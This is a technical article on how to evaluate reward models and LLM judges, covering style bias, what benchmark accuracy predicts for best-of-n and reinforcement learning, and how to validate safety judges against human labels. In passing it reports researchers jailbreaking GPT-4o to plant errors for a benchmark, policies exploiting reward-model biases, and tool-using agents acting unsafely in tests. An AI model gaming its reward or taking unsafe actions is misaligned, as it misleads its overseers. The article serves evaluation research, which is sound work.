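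The test covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, mostly from the same model, GPT-4o, so that a judge cannot score well by favoring the stronger model's writing. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution. Each safety pair contains a refusal and an answer, and the refusal is better when the request is harmful but not when it only sounds harmful. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each had three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

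| Better answer | Worse answer: concise | Worse answer: detailed | Worse answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

A judge that relied only on style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, while one that ignored style would score the same on all three.

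The rewriting changes some content as well as style. In the chat set, concise answers average 40 tokens (word pieces) and the Markdown versions more than 400, so the longer answers contain more information. Some people might reasonably prefer a longer answer with a small error to a concise correct one, but RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better.

The results have changed considerably since 2024. The table's first row comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues, and the second from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The other three rows come from Li and colleagues, who used a sample of 500 prompts.

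| Judge | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | scalar | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | scalar | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | scalar | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| JEV | compares two responses | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | compares two responses | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |

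The 2024 model had the best overall average in the original study, but it did worse than chance on hard pairs and scored 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs. It averaged 95.7% on safety pairs, probably because a refusal and a harmful answer differ in far more than style.

Bradley–Terry training need not cause style bias. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used only that objective, but trained on 26 million pairs selected with a mixture of human and LLM labelling. They also trained their strongest version on discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed. Hard accuracy depended heavily on the starting model. With the same 26 million pairs, it was 86.5% for the version built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70.1% for the one built on Qwen3 8B.

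Small differences between scores from different papers deserve little weight. InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, scored 50.7% on hard pairs in the original study and 62.8% in the 2025 study. Whether a model ranks first also depends on which other models the paper includes. Chen and colleagues report that RightDiff scores 76.1% overall on RM-Bench and surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8B Llama version had already averaged 92.8%.

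Many available reward models remain sensitive to style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar models, which averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The same models averaged 33% on a set drawn from real users' votes in which the preferred response conflicted with the usual style cues, and the 1.7B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 22.9% on that set.

The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the models. They looked for a direction C in a model's internal representation that varies with an attribute such as length, and then changed the weights w of the final scoring layer:

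w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. The researchers chose λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs fell by no more than a set amount. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and by 18 points on the pairs from users' votes. When the researchers used one edited model to select responses or to train a model, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a separate judge, rated the resulting responses similar in quality, with less needless length and flattery.

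## What a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as the reference labels. If the model scores the human-preferred response higher in 850 of 1,000 pairs, its accuracy is 85%. Random guessing would average 50%. Developers use reward models to pick the best of several responses, train other models or compare checkpoints. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it predicts success at some of these tasks much better than at others.

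### A test with artificial reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts. They then optimized a policy, the field's term for a language model in training, to score well with the copy, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

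share of possible gain = (score using the copy − starting score) / (score using the standard − starting score)

If a policy scores 2 on the standard at the start, scores 5 after being optimized for the copy, and would have scored 6 after being optimized for the standard itself, it achieves 75% of the possible gain.

The researchers optimized with best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the policy toward higher-scoring responses. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

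Wen and colleagues call the link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy weak. The correlations are not small, but they are too low to identify the single best reward model. The most accurate reward model would have had a mean reciprocal rank of 1 if it had always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if it had always produced the second best. It actually scored 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

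The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on other kinds of pairs correlated at between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, even mathematics accuracy hardly predicted mathematics results (0.15). For safety prompts, accuracy and results correlated at 0.69 with best-of-n and 0.53 with PPO. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly, for example from 0.64 to 0.67 with PPO.

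These figures may overstate accuracy's predictive value. Reversing labels at random adds noise, but real reward models also have systematic biases that a policy can learn to exploit.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why accuracy alone cannot be enough for reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses, of which response 3 is truly the best and response 1 the worst.

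| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

The argument has four steps.

1. **Training follows differences in reward.** Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make responses more likely if they score above the policy's average for that prompt. With A, no response is more than 0.01 from the average, so the policy barely changes. With B, response 1 is 0.5 below it and quickly becomes rarer.
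2. **Low variance makes learning slow.** The relevant quantity is the variance of the rewards over the responses that the policy itself tends to write. When it is low, the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also cannot grow quickly from there. The time needed for any fixed improvement, in true quality as well as in reward, is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.
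3. **Accuracy does not limit the variance.** Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and scores in a perfect order can be arbitrarily close together. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly. A very inaccurate one can teach quickly if it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else.
4. **The variance depends on the policy.** If a different policy writes only responses 2 and 3, the variance under B drops from 0.127 to 0.0025. One reward model can suit the first policy and another the second, so no single benchmark ranking can be right for both.

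Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would increase their variance without adding any information, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The proofs assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. The last two steps also assume a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately.

Razin and colleagues then tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. The table shows the two extreme mixtures and both versions of ArmoRM.

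| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed standard was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed standard, which is an artificial model, and may not appear elsewhere. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

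High variance alone does not make a reward model a good choice. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training with it raised its own scores the most. True quality did not rise as much, because the model was inaccurate. In longer runs, imperfect reward models also lost their early advantage over training with the true standard, as true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

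### Best-of-n sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Benchmark accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results, and the largest study found that it does.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. In every category except the last, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks.

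The researchers tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the scores predict results for general abilities such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, but none of the seven benchmarks tested safety. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among a few leading models.

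RewardBench 2 used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but above a moderate level, a higher benchmark score brought little further benefit. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a version of Tulu trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the tasks.

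This held only when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage, meaning the reward model started from the same model as the policy or a close relative. Results dropped sharply when the researchers trained Tulu with reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. One possible reason, based on Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model from another lineage may separate this policy's responses poorly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

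Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses instead of the original RewardBench responses. The correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

### Human votes as the outcome

The studies discussed so far measured success with other reward models or with benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one and a random lower-ranked response the "rejected" one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models'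 answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

The best copy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models produced no detectable improvement. One of the four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average score in the original RM-Bench study.

The researchers tested which of many statistics would have predicted these results. The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 pairs from ordinary Chatbot Arena users, which are part of the resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its correlation with the results was 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Among these top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively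 with the results. How well a reward model reproduced people's ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with the results.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the best of many statistics the researchers tried, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate the correlation. The experiment covered only one starting model and one training method.

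For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed an automated judge to label preference pairs for training. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on RewardBench 2 than an LLM judge based on Qwen3 235B. In early experiments, however, the Skywork model's labels produced significantly worse fine-tuned models, so they chose the LLM judge. This is a useful warning, but they mention it in an appendix without numbers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

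In their main experiments, they created preference data with several methods, then trained both a policy and a reward model on each dataset. One method paired responses from a large and a very small Qwen model and labeled the large model's response as better. With DPO, this data produced the best policy, with an average gain of 0.137 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for randomly chosen pairs. It also produced the worst reward model, which improved by 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Evidently, data can train a policy well without training a reward model to score well on the benchmark.

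A benchmark may predict downstream results better when it resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's needs. Accuracy on these pairs predicted best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier tests of personal preference did. Some of that advantage may arise because the researchers judged the results by the same kind of personal criteria they had used to write the pairs.

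### Agreement within a prompt

Some developers validate a judge by correlating its scores with the reference scores across all responses to all prompts. This global correlation can be high even if the judge cannot tell which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, response 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
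| Hard prompt, response 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, response 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The global correlation is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores responses to the easy prompt higher than responses to the hard one. But for each prompt, it scores the worse response higher. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation gives the within-prompt correlation, which is −1.

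In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four responses from similar models. GPT-5's scores had a global correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and those differences don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

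To measure the practical effect, Landesberg used the recovery rate, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selections capture:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.60, the best responses average 0.80 and the judge's picks average 0.65, recovery is (0.65 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

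The gap appeared with five other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference scores came with the dataset rather than from human votes collected for this study, so the results may not show how well the judges agree with people. The difference between the two kinds of correlation does not depend on who supplied the scores. Global correlation is even harder to interpret for a reward model trained only on pairs of responses, because the model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

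Benchmark accuracy avoids this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. It can still be misleading if the worse responses are obviously bad. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the share of untied pairs that GPT-5 ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the original four responses.

#### Scoring separately or comparing directly

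Much of GPT-5's difficulty came from ties. It used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg therefore asked GPT-5 directly which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties but whose reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time when it gave a preference. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish some responses that it had scored the same. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised both recovery figures somewhat.

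However, when the judge had to choose among four responses by comparing every pair, direct comparison lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These trials used only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is also far from its 21.0% in the main study, so the small trial poorly estimates the size of the effect. A developer who plans to choose among four responses should test the judge on sets of four.

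### Which statistic fits which use

Landesberg's finding concerns choices among responses to one prompt, not rankings of whole models. A judge that is poor at choosing among responses can still be good at ranking models, because some of its errors cancel over many prompts. Suppose checkpoint B gives a better response than checkpoint A on 55% of prompts, and the judge identifies the better response 70% of the time, whichever checkpoint wrote it. The judge will prefer B on 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52% of prompts, so B still wins, though its lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

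In Frick and colleagues' data, GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with only 67.7% of individual human votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking. Those models came from many developers and differed widely in quality. Checkpoints from one training run are much closer in quality, so even a small length bias could reverse their order.

Landesberg considers global correlation often appropriate for comparing whole models. But it is a weak basis for comparing checkpoints on the same prompts, because the differences between prompts that raise the correlation cancel out. The evidence supports using a different statistic for checkpoints.

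| Use of the reward model or judge | Most relevant statistic |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Recovery on sets of similar responses, with the same n as in use |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Results of a short training run with the actual policy; accuracy and reward variance on its responses can help screen candidates |
| Labeling pairs for DPO | Results of a trial fine-tuning run; accuracy on pairs from ordinary users can help screen candidates |
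| Ranking models from different developers | Correlation between the judge's ranking and a human ranking of such models |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Agreement with human comparisons of checkpoints |

None of these studies had a reward model choose among checkpoints of one training run, so their correlations don't show how well it would do so. To test this, a developer needs human comparisons of responses to the same prompts from several checkpoints, ideally from more than one past run. The developer can then apply the recovery formula to checkpoints instead of responses. For example, if people prefer four checkpoints to a fixed baseline model on 48%, 50%, 53% and 57% of prompts, the average is 52%. A judge that selects the third checkpoint recovers (53 − 52) / (57 − 52) = 20% of the possible gain, regardless of its accuracy on RewardBench 2.

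## Designing a validation study against human labels

In a validation study, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labeled, and researchers use the human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The estimates depend heavily on how the researchers choose the sample and collect the labels.

### Fixing the use and the policy

The study starts with a written statement of the conclusion the scores should support and a written policy that both the raters and the judge will apply. The policy should settle common edge cases before anyone labels a response. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use tools, for example to manage files or control smart-home devices. Each test stops just before a risky decision, and a panel of LLM judges labels the agent's next action. Under its rules, an action is unsafe if it causes, advances or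 fails to prevent a specific risk written down for that scenario. An action that is merely worse than the best option counts as safe, and so does a refusal unless its wording advances the risk.

Reusing labels from an existing dataset saves money, but those labels may follow a different policy. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found this problem in two public datasets of paired responses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer response even if both are harmful, and an LLM judge labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" marks the less helpful response, and the judge labeled 87.2% of the rejected responses safe, including a refusal to reveal a US senator's home address. Anyone who treated "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe when checking a judge would count many correct verdicts as mistakes.

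### Choosing the responses

The sample should come from the models and prompts that the judge will score in use. Kumar and colleagues developed a new way to train models to refuse harmful requests, and they used GPT-4o-mini to judge all their results. To validate the judge, they took 200 responses from three model families and three sets of harmful prompts. They included three versions of each model: one with no safety training, one trained with ordinary DPO and one trained with the new method. The sample therefore covered every kind of response in their main comparison.

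AURA-Eval used a narrower sample, in which people checked the safety of actions from only four leading models. Its panel of judges then scored 20 models, many of them much less safe. When an agent had no safe way to do what the user asked, the leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases and ordinary open-weight models in 58–83%. The human labels therefore do not show how accurately the panel scores the other 16 models.

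The responses should also answer different prompts where possible. The usual interval formulas assume independent observations, but a model that mishandles a prompt once will often mishandle it again. Ten responses to one prompt therefore contain less information than one response to each of ten prompts. Shang and colleagues built 1,249 test items from only 157 scenarios, so they resampled whole scenarios instead of single items when they calculated intervals for differences in unsafe rates.

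### Collecting the human labels

Raters should not know which model wrote a response or how the judge labeled it. A rater who sees the judge's verdict may go along with it, which inflates agreement, and a rater who knows the model may expect it to behave well or badly. Blinding matters most when researchers label responses themselves, because they have a stake in the result. In Kumar and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labeled all 200 responses, seeing only the prompt and the response.

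Several people should label each response independently, with a rule for settling disputes. In AURA-Eval, three people from a pool of six labeled each item, and reviewers settled unresolved cases. AURA-Eval kept the individual labels as well as the final ones, so readers can see how often the raters disagreed. It also dropped 8 of 251 items, none from the action-safety sample, because the scenario was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. Dropping ambiguous items usually makes a judge look better than it will be in use, so a study should report how many it dropped.

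Specialized content needs expert raters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared LLM judges with human grades on essays, biology questions, DNA-ordering tasks and harmful requests. On 48 biology questions, GPT-4.1's grades differed from those of doctoral-level biologists by a mean absolute error of 0.120, as a share of the whole scale. The error for three research assistants with at most introductory college biology averaged 0.187. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for individual graders, and three people are a very small sample. Still, the assistants made enough errors that using their grades as reference labels would have counted some of the judge's correct scores as wrong. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate judges against domain experts before deployment.

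### Reporting both error rates

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the human raters labeled 112 responses unsafe and 88 safe. The judge missed 13 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one safe response.

| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Judge: safe** | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| **Total** | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 186 of 200 responses (93%). In this sample, its sensitivity was 88% (99/112) and its specificity was 99% (87/88).

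A single agreement figure can hide a large difference between the two error rates. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore center AICET, describes tests in which 14 models judged whether feedback was valid. Each recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback.

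Cohen's kappa makes such a judge look less impressive by removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, the humans labeled 56% of the responses unsafe and the judge labeled 50% unsafe. If both had assigned labels at random with those frequencies, they would have agreed on "unsafe" for 0.56 × 0.50 = 28% of responses and on "safe" for 0.44 × 0.50 = 22%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and

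κ = (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86

For the feedback judge in the previous example, chance agreement is 85%, so its 89% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.25.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an evaluation of 21 judges from nine providers, criticizes the common practice of reporting only exact-match agreement because it overstates how well judges tell responses apart. Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges also recommends chance-corrected measures, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), along with scoring the same output several times and comparing at least two different judges.

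Kappa is a useful addition to the two error rates but cannot replace them. It depends on the share of unsafe responses. If only 2% of responses were unsafe and the GPT-4o-mini judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its agreement would rise from 93% to about 99%, but its kappa would fall from 0.86 to about 0.7. Kappa also doesn't distinguish missed unsafe responses from wrongly flagged safe ones. A judge that missed one unsafe response and wrongly flagged 13 safe ones in the same sample would also have a kappa of 0.86, although it would suit different uses.

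Average error on a graded scale has the same limitation. On 596 HarmBench responses that people had graded from 0 (refusal) to 3 (full compliance), Dev and colleagues found an error of 0.098 for GPT-4.1 and 0.346 for Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for grading. GPT-4.1's error could mean that it was one point off on 29% of the responses, or that it confused complete refusals with full compliance on 10% of them, which would be much worse for a violation rate.

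### Intervals and sample size

Each error rate needs an interval. A standard choice for proportions is the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion p among n responses, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) works poorly near 0% and 100%. For a specificity of 87/88, it gives an upper limit of 101%.

The Wilson intervals for Kumar and colleagues' judge are 81% to 93% for sensitivity and 94% to 99.8% for specificity. The specificity interval is narrower, but it creates more uncertainty about the number of violations when they are rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and the judge catches 88 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 20 safe responses if its specificity were 99.8%, and about 590 if it were 94%.

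| Specificity | False alarms among 9,900 safe responses | Reported violation rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 20 | 1.1% | 81% |
| 94% | 594 | 6.8% | 13% |

If the true rate is 1%, the judge could report anywhere from about 1% to nearly 7%, and 88 safe responses are too few to narrow that range. Even if a judge wrongly flags none of n safe responses, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 safe responses with no false alarms.

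The number of labels needed is roughly n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h², where p is the expected rate and h is the desired margin on either side. The last column of the table gives the number of randomly chosen responses that people would have to label if 2% of responses were unsafe.

| Target | Labels needed | Random responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 88%, within 5 points | 160 unsafe | 8,100 |
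| Sensitivity near 88%, within 3 points | 450 unsafe | 22,500 |
| Specificity near 99%, within 1 point | 380 safe | 390 |
| Specificity near 99%, within 0.5 points | 1,520 safe | 1,550 |

Safe responses are easy to find, so researchers can estimate specificity precisely without much labeling. Estimating sensitivity precisely takes more labeling because most labeled responses turn out to be safe. They therefore look for ways to include more unsafe responses in the sample.

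### Sampling by the judge's own label

A common shortcut is to label equal numbers of responses the judge flagged and responses it passed. This provides plenty of unsafe responses, but the judge's error rates on the sample don't match its error rates in actual use.

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, checked GPT-4o this way. Three of the authors each labeled 76 responses that the judge had passed and 76 that it had flagged. On average, they overturned 1.8% of the passes and 11.8% of the flags. (The paper's table prints these averages as 1.67% and 11.33%, but its own counts give the slightly higher figures.)

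To turn these numbers into a sensitivity, a developer also needs f, the share of all responses that the judge flags:

sensitivity = f × a / [f × a + (1 − f) × m]

Here a is the share of flagged responses that people confirm as unsafe, and m is the share of passed responses that people call unsafe. Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 responses. Of the 500 flagged responses, 88.2%, or 441, are unsafe. Of the 9,500 passed responses, 1.75%, or 167, are unsafe. The judge has therefore flagged 441 of the 608 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 73%. If it had flagged half of the responses, with the same a and m, its sensitivity would be 98%.

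| Share of responses flagged | Implied sensitivity | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 89% |
| 20% | 93% | 97% |
| 5% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 34% | 99.9% |

Sensitivity falls as the flag rate falls because a small share of the responses the judge passes are unsafe, and a lower flag rate means more passed responses. At a flag rate of 5%, each passed response in the sample represents 19 times as many responses as each flagged one, so a few human labels can change the result. One of the three annotators called none of the 76 passed responses unsafe, while another called three unsafe. Sensitivity ranges from 52% to 100% depending on which annotator's labels are used.

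The flag rate can determine whether a judge overstates or understates the violation rate. Hashemzadeh and colleagues found that people overturned far more of their judge's flags than its passes, and concluded that the judge was conservative, meaning too quick to call responses unsafe. At those overturn rates, the judge overstates the violation rate when it flags more than about 13% of responses. Below that, it misses more violations than it raises false alarms, so it understates the rate. The judge flagged about 9% of responses from the safest model in the study.

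Kumar and colleagues also chose their 200 responses by the judge's label, taking 100 that it flagged and 100 that it passed. The sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 99% therefore apply only to a set in which the judge flags half of the responses. If the judge flagged 5% of responses and humans overturned its labels at the same rates, its sensitivity would be 29%.

All these projections assume that the overturn rates stay the same as the flag rate falls. The rates may change, because a safer model's passed responses probably contain fewer violations. Labeling responses from that model would test the assumption.

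Sampling by the judge's label is still valid if the researchers record how many responses they drew from each group and weight the results accordingly. The best split between flagged and passed responses depends on which error rate matters. The next table shows the approximate 95% margins of error from 1,000 labels. It assumes a judge that flags 5% of responses, with 88% of its flags correct and 1.75% of its passes wrong.

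| Flagged / passed responses labeled | Sensitivity (73%) | Specificity (99.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 950 (as in a random sample) | ± 9.7 points | ± 0.48 points |
| 200 / 800 | ± 10.4 points | ± 0.24 points |
| 500 / 500 | ± 13.1 points | ± 0.15 points |

Labeling more flagged responses improves the estimate of specificity, because all false alarms are among them. The estimate of sensitivity depends mostly on the passed responses, which contain all the misses. The 200/800 split halves the margin of error for specificity and widens the margin for sensitivity only slightly. An equal split suits a developer who mainly wants to know the judge's precision.

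### Sampling hard cases

Shang and colleagues chose items partly by how much their judges disagreed, deliberately including many on which the judges were split. On action safety, the majority verdict of five LLM judges matched the human label on 66 of 84 items (78.6%, 95% interval 68.7% to 86.0%).

| Verdict of the five judges | Items | Matched the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 38 | 37 (97.4%) |
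| Split | 46 | 29 (63.0%) |

The 78.6% figure describes this mixture, not the whole benchmark. If the judges were unanimous on 90% of all items, for example, these two rates would imply 94% overall agreement. The interval accounts only for chance variation within the sample, not for the difference between the sample's mixture and the benchmark's.

Split verdicts can also help direct human effort, because people learn more per label from cases on which judges disagree, provided that the analysis weights those cases correctly. Unanimous cases still need some human labels, because judges can share a mistake. With 37 of 38 unanimous verdicts correct, their error rate could be as high as 13%.

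Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Hashemzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with their GPT-4o judge on 90.9% of safety labels, and Claude Opus agreed on 92.1%. GPT-4o's labels are therefore unlikely to be idiosyncratic, but all three models could still be making the same errors.

### Reporting error rates for each model

If the judge will be used to compare models, the study should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. The overall error rates can be accurate even when the judge is too lenient with one model and too strict with another.

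Kumar and colleagues' main result depends on this. Their judge found harmful responses to 23.5% of prompts after ordinary DPO training and 9.9% after training with the new method, a difference of 13.6 percentage points. Because nearly all the judge's errors were misses, they argue that the true difference is probably larger. That follows if the judge misses the same share of each version's unsafe responses, since it then misses more responses from the version that produces more unsafe ones. But if 13% of the passed responses are unsafe for each version, as in the pooled sample, the judge misses more unsafe responses from the version trained with the new method, because more of that version's responses passed. The true rates would then be about 33% and 21%, and the difference would shrink to 11.7 points. The new method has the lower rate under both assumptions, but only separate error rates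 for each version could show whether the published difference is too small or too large.

The sample contained about 67 responses from each training condition, too few for useful separate estimates. Researchers need about 200 unsafe responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when a judge catches 90% of one model's unsafe responses and 80% of another's.

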